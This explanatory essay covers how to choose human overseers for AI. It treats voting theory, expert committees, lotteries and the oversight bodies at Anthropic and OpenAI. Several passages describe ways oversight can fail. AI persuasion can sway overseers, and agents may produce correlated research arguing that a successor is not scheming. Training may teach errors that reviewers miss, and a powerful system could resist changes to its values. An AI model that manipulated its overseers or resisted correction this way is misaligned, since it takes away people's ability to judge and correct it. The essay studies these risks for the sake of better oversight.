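In their model, each person values every answer at between 0 and 1. People choose between two answers by the usual RLHF formula, except that the difference in value is first multiplied by *s*, which measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

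(*s*/2) × (1 + e^(−*s*)) / (1 − e^(−*s*)).

This is about 2.5 when *s* is 5, and about 5 when *s* is 10. Collecting comparisons from more people doesn't help, because the limit holds even with infinitely many.

For example, let *s* be 5, and suppose that a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group picks the special answer 99 percent of the time. The second group has a slight preference against it, so they pick it 38 percent of the time. The special answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, as the other answers do, so the developer can't tell it apart from them. But its average value is 0.2, while theirs is 0.08, so a developer who picks one of the others loses more than half of the possible benefit.

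Ordinary RLHF's distortion can be about twice this limit when people choose very reliably. It can be far higher when the developer keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, as developers usually do, because the worst case then grows exponentially with *s*. Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always stays within the limit. It looks for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model that also stays close to the starting behaviour. It does this without giving each answer a score.

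These are worst cases and don't measure how much real chatbots lose. But they show that the "typical user" whom training seems to serve, and whom Gölz and colleagues call "mythical", may be as imaginary as Daniels's average airman.

Giving strong feelings more weight could mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. If a developer asked raters how much they cared, they would also have a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count doesn't fully remove this incentive, since raters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

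### Mistakes that typical people share

Taking the median answer removes the mistakes of a few unusual people, but it keeps systematic errors, such as raters' dislike of hedging, and widely shared moral mistakes. A typical free citizen of ancient Greece would have accepted slavery, and it would be surprising if our own time were the first without such mistakes. Comparing a candidate with the majority can't reveal them, because a candidate who shares them would get a perfect score. Early opponents of slavery held views far from the median of their day, so a rule that ignores extreme answers would have discarded their views along with mistaken ones.

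A developer who asks people again every few years can at least update an AI system as their beliefs change. That would have done little for people who were enslaved before beliefs about slavery changed, and it isn't possible if the system becomes powerful enough to resist changes to its values.

### How easily AI changes people's minds

An overseer may also start with sensible views and lose them by talking to the system she oversees. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled humans persuade people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and then rated it again. In the first experiment, these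 conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's opinions relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
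| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for preparation time and for each conversation, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans.

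The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write and reply at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, closely predicted how persuasive it was. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

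The fourth experiment tested whether people would also act differently. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised them by about 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who approves an AI agent's plan right after talking to the agent does so while the effect is strongest.

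People don't seem much better at resisting an AI's arguments when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and it was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at spreading them. But that instruction works only if the AI follows it, which is what an overseer is there to check.

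AI persuasion appears to be much weaker in everyday use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence it has the real-world effects these experiments suggest. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly with a chatbot they built. First, 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

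Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The secret effect was so small partly because basic income rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations among people who did receive the arguments. In those conversations, the chatbot typically devoted only 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants in the open conversation also gave their opinions immediately afterwards, while the others might have last seen an argument weeks earlier.

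These results are more reassuring about people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday than about overseers. A debate judge has to read arguments about the question she must decide, and a run-time overseer may have to read an agent's case for its own plan. Both situations are closer to the open conversation than to the secret one. People who received the secret arguments were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, but an overseer can't stop reading what the system writes without giving up her job.

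But an overseer expects the system to make mistakes and may have time to check its claims, while most participants had little reason to check them. An opposing AI can also help the overseer, as it did for Rahman's judges. Changing someone's opinion about a policy is different from convincing a programmer that faulty code works, because the programmer can run it.

None of this proves that typical people are worse overseers than others in this respect. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants. The lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so choosing a more knowledgeable overseer may help a little. Taking the median of many overseers would not help if they all talked to the same AI, because an AI that moves everyone's answer by 13 points also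 moves the median by 13 points.

### Legitimacy and common sense

The best reason to involve ordinary people is that they have to live with the results. Conitzer and colleagues argue that broader input would make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to make factual feedback more accurate, because a more varied group is less likely to miss something important, though it wouldn't correct systematic errors.

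Ordinary people also notice things that specialists overlook. A tax lawyer may approve a chatbot's explanation because every sentence is correct, while a shop owner can see that nobody without a law degree would understand it. Some questions that developers give to specialists are not really technical, such as how readily a chatbot should send people to hospital. Patients are the ones who wait all night for nothing or stay at home when they should have gone, so they have at least as good a claim as physicians to decide.

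This is a reason to ask many patients, but it gives little support to appointing one typical patient. As Coyne argues about raters, being asked for an opinion doesn't by itself give someone authority over others. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a group that represents everyone affected, or letting the people affected elect representatives or delegate their vote to someone they trust. If a developer hires a woman because her age, income and opinions are close to the median, she may have plenty of common sense, but nobody voted for her, and people who disagree with her decisions can't replace her.

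## Expert committees

The LessWrong commenter suspected that supporters of human oversight were picturing a small committee of academics. Such a committee is a natural alternative to a typical person. A developer can choose members who know more than most people, and corrupting a committee takes more bribes than corrupting one person. If the members make different mistakes, their combined verdict can also be better than any one member's.

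### When a majority beats its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose that *n* people, with *n* odd, answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that one person's being right makes nobody else more or less likely to be right. The probability that the majority is right is

P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

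where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes in which more than half are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. If *p* is below one half, the accuracy falls towards zero.

| Each member is right | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
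|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 73% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 38% | 16% |

Someone who is right 45 percent of the time is slightly less accurate than a coin flip, but a committee of 101 such people, voting independently and deciding by majority, is wrong about five times in six. A developer who doubts that experts beat chance on some question therefore has no reason to appoint more of them.

The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. It applies to whether a piece of code contains a back door, but it applies to how much privacy people should give up for safety only if that question has a correct answer too.

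Real experts also break the assumption of independence. Secret voting stops them from copying each other, but they have usually read the same evidence, learned the same methods and concepts, and worked under the same conditions. If the evidence misleads one of them, it probably misleads the rest. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if the members' errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A committee of *n* members is then worth roughly

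*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of members who are right varies as much from question to question as it would in an independent committee of that size. However many people join, the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

Suppose the evidence points to the right answer on three quarters of questions, and each expert is right on 70 percent of those. On the other quarter the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right on 30 percent. Each expert is then right 60 percent of the time overall, as in the table's first row, but the correlation between any two experts is 0.125. Nine such experts are equivalent to 4.5 independent ones, and 101 are equivalent to about 7.5. A majority of nine is right about 70 percent of the time. A majority of 101 is right about 75 percent of the time, because it correctly answers almost all the questions with good evidence but almost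 none of those with misleading evidence.

Considering the two kinds of question separately doesn't rescue the theorem. The experts' errors are independent within each kind, but the theorem also assumes that the experts are better than chance, and on the misleading questions they are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable but that even huge ones are not infallible.

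### Confident members and discussion

A committee can also give some votes more weight than others. If members' errors are independent, the most accurate rule weights each vote by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the member is right. Suppose one member is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent. A simple majority would be right 79 percent of the time, less often than the best member alone. The formula gives that member a weight of 2.2 and each of the others 0.4, so the committee always follows the best member and is right 90 percent of the time.

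Developers rarely know *p*, but they can ask raters how confident they are. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open question whether weighting by confidence would improve alignment. A developer could give less weight to choices a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

Confidence weighting can easily go wrong if it relies on members' own estimates of their accuracy. Suppose two members are right 80 percent of the time and say so, while a third is right 70 percent of the time but always claims to be 95 percent sure. The third member's vote has a weight of 2.9, and the other two votes have a combined weight of 2.8, so the third member wins whenever the other two agree on a different answer. In those cases, the other two are right 87 percent of the time. A developer can avoid this by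 testing members on questions with known answers and basing the weights on their measured accuracy.

AISI also asks whether raters should discuss their preferences before rating. Discussion can spread both good evidence and errors. If eight of a committee's nine members defer to the most senior one, *ρ* is 1 and the committee provides only one independent judgment.

One of the studies the agenda cites, by Bahrami and colleagues (2010), had pairs of people judge which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, but pairs of very different ability did worse. This fits a model in which people share only how confident they feel. If their sensitivities to the target are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the pair's is (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2. Two people with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach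 about 1.27 together. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 they reach only 0.92, because the weaker member doesn't realise how unreliable their confidence is. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one is at least 41 percent as sensitive. An oversight committee's questions are much harder to describe than a faint target, but the result is a reason to be careful about adding a weak member just to have more opinions.

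Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that splitting a crowd into small groups can keep some of the benefits of discussion without letting errors spread through the whole crowd. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. A developer with nine experts could let them talk in three separate groups of three and then combine the groups' verdicts.

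The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, keeps committee members apart. They answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. This lets them learn from a colleague's evidence without knowing whether the colleague is famous.

An hour's discussion between five people takes five hours of work, enough for 15 separate judgements at 20 minutes each. A developer therefore has to weigh better judgements against having more of them. AISI asks a similar question about giving raters more time to think.

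### Political experts

Under the jury theorem, it matters greatly whether experts are better than chance, and on some subjects they barely are. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who were paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they were hardly more accurate than assigning every possible outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that extrapolated from the past. They did beat a group of undergraduates, but specialists' forecasts about their own region or subject were no better than those of well-informed experts from other fields.

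How the experts thought mattered more than what they had studied. Those who drew on many ideas and readily admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident, so a developer who appoints well-known commentators may be selecting for overconfidence.

Expertise is useful in some fields. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable expert intuition only where there are stable patterns to learn and enough feedback to learn them. An anaesthetist finds out within minutes whether a dose was right, while someone who predicts the fall of a government may wait years and then explain away a wrong prediction. A developer can use these conditions to decide when to trust experts. A security engineer who has spent years finding flaws and watching attackers exploit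 them probably meets them. Nobody has had any practice predicting how a system more intelligent than any human will behave, so nobody meets them for that task.

### Moral experts

Overseers also have to make moral judgements, and developers might look to professional ethicists for these. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers should be better at this than most people because they know how to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts and theories, and are paid to spend their days thinking about moral problems.

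In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral puzzles affects philosophers' answers less than other people's. They gave the puzzles to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 academics from other fields, and 1,389 people who weren't academics. Some of the puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one other person's death, for example by pushing that person in front of it or diverting it onto the track where they are standing. The order affected philosophers' answers about as much as those of the other groups. It even influenced whether philosophers afterwards endorsed general moral principles, such as that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

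In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect of order, or a separate effect of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, which suggests that the philosophers hadn't simply answered too quickly. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues were no less affected.

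These results show that ethicists share some biases with everyone else, though ethicists could still be better at other things, such as noticing that a rule has an unacceptable consequence. A developer can also reduce this bias's effect on a committee's decisions by having each member read the cases in a different random order. The bias then becomes more like random error, which the members' votes can partly cancel out, instead of pushing them all in the same direction.

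For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, another philosopher, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these, they could also check what people had done. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but didn't behave clearly better on any. For example, 60 percent of them thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other departments. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors in other departments.

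An ethicist who doesn't follow her own advice may still give good advice, so this study is poor evidence against her judgement. It is better evidence about integrity, and a developer shouldn't assume that someone who has thought hard about right and wrong will resist a bribe.

The larger difficulty with moral expertise is that there is no agreed way to check it. A developer can test a chemist's claim by running the reaction, but has no comparable test for an ethicist's claim about euthanasia. The developer can't rely on consensus either, because ethicists disagree. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, roughly a third leaned towards each of the three main families of moral theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties and rights, or by the character they express. Whoever picks the ethicists can therefore largely determine the committee's conclusions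 in advance. Singer's argument gives a developer good reason to have ethicists write out the considerations on each side for others to evaluate, but less reason to give them the deciding votes.

### When alignment experts disagree

Experts might seem better suited to technical questions about AI safety. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, whose results people can verify and on which experts reliably agree, from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as telling whether there is a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes something look like a bus. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

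Bowkis and colleagues consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe, and people review it. A reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, reveals about whether a much more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues point out that schemes such as debate and iterated amplification break a large question into smaller ones and assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each. Experts may disagree on questions like the reviewer's. Breaking down the problem is still useful if the smaller questions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often they are.

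Experts may also agree and be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, so a committee of leading physicists would have voted for it by a large majority. Physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake with a very powerful AI system, because they might not discover it until after they release the system.

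Errors can also build up when reviewers combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, all suggesting that its successor isn't scheming, and all relying on one unproven theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking the successor has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent. But if the reviewer still thinks there is a one in five chance that the theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the chance is about 10 percent. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred, even if no paper contained a mistake.

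Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all accept the theory. Training could make this worse, because if developers train the agents to win reviewers' approval, the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. The reviewers' errors may then be much more correlated on the research they receive than they were when the developer tested them. Agents may also produce so much research that the reviewers have to hurry.

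Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges carefully, and using structured methods such as Delphi, but expect that these won't be enough because human judgement has limits. One way they suggest to find out what works is to give non-experts completed research problems whose answers the AI system hasn't seen, let them use AI agents, and vary how the teams are organised. Developers could learn from this whether, for example, three reviewers find more errors working separately than together. The experiment wouldn't reveal much about arguments that no human can follow.

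### Letting specialists rule answers out

On a committee that answers questions from many fields, most members will lack the relevant knowledge most of the time. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only about their own field. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out a heart problem.

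The method uses multiple-choice questions with *K* possible answers, each from a different field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one of the *K* options.

Even if all the specialists say no, the developer can estimate how often an AI system is right. Let *A* be the system's true accuracy. When the system is right, it never picks the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and since the developer chose the specialist at random, the chance that this is the option ruled out is 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids that option, then 1 − *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). Rearranging gives the estimator

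*Â* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Suppose there are four options and, 90 percent of the time, the system avoids the one ruled out. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many samples.

A partial answer, which only rules out an option, gives the developer less information than a full answer. The developer needs *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) partial answers to match the precision of *n* full ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 70 percent, matching 100 full answers takes 386 partial ones. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, it takes 7,100.

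Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical abstracts and on Japanese financial reports, with each industry standing in for a different analyst. On the abstracts, they estimated a model's accuracy at 70.4 percent from full answers and 68.8 percent from partial answers. On 496 financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19 percent from full answers and 11 percent from partial answers. The partial-answer estimate had a standard deviation of about 16 points, which made it nearly useless. Using a larger set of reports and combining both kinds of answer made the estimates much steadier.

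The researchers also used partial answers to choose between automatically designed AI agents. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts. However, the researchers tried both the raw and the corrected score and reported whichever worked better.

The researchers generated the specialists' replies from the known answers instead of asking real specialists, so every reply was correct. Real cardiologists sometimes wrongly rule out heart disease, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. An error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate by three points when there are four options and by 15 points when there are 16. Specialties also overlap, and many questions about AI don't come with a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes create one, for instance by asking the engineers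 responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part.

The method works best for measuring a system's accuracy across many questions. It doesn't tell a developer whether to trust a particular answer, unless the specialist says yes or rules out the system's answer. To check one answer, the developer could ask all the specialists about the same question, but that brings back the cost of a full committee.

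### Who appoints the committee

Even a well-designed committee can't do much if the people it supervises can ignore or replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both created oversight bodies meant to put their missions before profit, with quite different powers.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic later explained that they do this in consultation with the company.

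The trustees' main power is to choose directors. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that this majority is four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

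The trust doesn't fully control one of the four seats that give it a majority on the board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's structure, explains that if the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees vote on the decision. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders, sits on that committee. If the committee and the employees both oppose the trustees, the trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

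The trust also did not always use the power it had. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust's directors therefore made up only half of the board, and under the rules at the time, the chief executive could usually break a tie.

The trustees also can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Even the board's role is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

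Stockholders can also overrule the trustees. In the original design, a large enough supermajority could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required supermajority grows over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors could still end the trust this way. Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong. This is reasonable, since a committee that elects its own members could otherwise become impossible to remove, but it gives stockholders the final say.

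OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports, it can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, an internal staff group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and chief executive Sam Altman or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all the directors of the commercial company.

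A board can't always use its legal powers, as OpenAI's history shows. In November 2023, the board fired its CEO, Sam Altman. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about AI safety. But directors who want to stop a dangerous release could face the same opposition.

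In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The company's own staff made this decision, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons without outsiders forcing it to. It doesn't show what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a model that Altman wanted to release.

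### Capture, shared background and legitimacy

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they are supposed to watch, which economists call capture. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken steps against it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the chair of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

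Trustees who own no shares may still have reasons to go easy on the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been too easy on the company, but the remaining trustees now know that such a move is possible. Many governments make officials wait before they can work for a company they have regulated, and a similar rule would help here. One long term without re-election might also be better than one-year terms, since a trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within months.

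Members who choose their own successors may choose people like themselves. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and an astrophysicist who had been a dean at Harvard. They come from different fields, but all four have led prominent American institutions, and none is known mainly for AI research. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This focus may suit trustees whose job is to choose directors, but it would be a weakness if they had to judge whether a model was deceiving its testers. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, had worked on RLHF, debate and iterated amplification. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

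A developer can measure how similar members' judgements are by having them record their verdicts before they talk and comparing their mistakes on questions whose answers later become known. Reducing this similarity can help more than adding members. With a correlation of 0.125, nine experts are worth 4.5 independent ones. Doubling the committee to 18 raises this to 5.8, while keeping nine members and reducing the correlation to 0.05 raises it to 6.4.

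The public has no vote on who sits on either body. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to protect everyone affected by its AI, but the people affected can't remove them or sue them for neglecting their duty. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes lawyers as saying that the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's rules. In October 2026, loops argued that Anthropic should publish the agreement that governs the trust, because the public has an interest in who controls increasingly capable AI.

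OpenAI's arrangement gives the public slightly more influence, because California's voters elect the attorney general who signed the agreement. The company could still try to change the terms, and Fortune quotes a warning that it might ask to do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Publishing such agreements lets outsiders see when a committee breaks its own rules or a company rewrites them, but they still have no say in who the committee's members are.

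## Choosing overseers by lot

The public has no say in who joins Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee. A lottery, which political theorists call sortition, would give everyone a chance of a seat, and nobody could win one through charm or connections. Ancient Athens filled most public offices this way, and many countries still choose jurors by lot.

A developer could draw one person and do whatever that person wants, or draw a panel that discusses a question and votes. If the lottery picks a dangerous person, she controls everything when she serves alone but has only one vote on a panel.

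### Drawing one ballot

Random dictatorship is a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's choice. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a simple version in which everyone ranks the options on a ballot, someone draws one ballot from a hat, and the top option on that ballot wins.

Nobody can gain by lying on such a ballot. Ana's ballot has an effect only if it comes out of the hat, and then she gets whatever she put first, so she should put her true favourite there. Under the Borda count, by contrast, she might do better by ranking her favourite's closest rival last, even if she quite likes it.

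Gibbard proved that hardly any other voting schemes are immune to lying. The proof covers every scheme that turns people's rankings into a probability for each option. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking, the scheme must be a random mixture of schemes in which either only one person's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win. Drawing two options from a hat and voting between them meets this condition, but everybody may dislike both options. If there are at least three options, and the scheme must never pick one that everybody ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship remains, though some people may have a better chance of being the dictator than others.

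This result doesn't apply to the median spending limit in the earlier example. Gibbard allows people to rank the options in any order, but everyone in that example prefers limits closer to the one they favor.

Gibbard called all the schemes that are immune to lying, including random dictatorship, "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide, and he thought the immunity didn't make up for their defects. One defect is that they miss compromises. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a favourite rule for a chatbot, worth 10 to its supporter and 0 to the other person, and a third rule is worth 8 to both. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each of them 5 on average, so both would prefer the third rule. Gibbard proved that no scheme immune to lying can always avoid such losses, unless it lets the same person decide every time.

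Gibbard's main theorem also assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that once people can rank options as equal, no version of random dictatorship is both efficient and able to prevent people from gaining by lying about their preferences.

People can fill in their ballots honestly and still choose badly. The timing of the draw also affects how vulnerable the lottery is to bribery. If people fill in their ballots before the draw, a briber has to pay a large share of the population to have a good chance of success. If the developer draws a person first and lets her decide afterwards, as when it appoints a random person as overseer, the briber only has to pay her. The lottery also doesn't protect her from the effects of power. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, and many still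 became more selfish.

### Bargaining against a lottery

A lottery can give dangerous people influence even if it is never held. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could decide how to act by imagining a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and then vote. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives small groups some influence, because a bare majority can't simply ignore them.

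Later writers applied this parliament to coherent extrapolated volition, with one delegate for every human being. If the delegates reach no deal, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator, so each delegate compares any proposed deal with that outcome.

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how badly this can go. In its example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. The fanatics would trade their small chance of inflicting that punishment for the near certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates also prefer the lesser punishment to the risk of the worst one. So nearly all the delegates vote for the lesser punishment, even though it would be inflicted on almost the whole population.

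Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note and put simple numbers on it. The note appears in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. Suppose that 99 percent of people would use the AI to produce a future worth +1 to the others, and that 1 percent are spoilers, people who truly prefer outcomes that are terrible for others, and would produce one worth −100. For someone who isn't a spoiler, the lottery is worth

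0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future in which that person gets nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better. The spoilers can therefore demand that the AI use all its resources their way in exchange for not hurting anyone, and the other 99 percent should accept.

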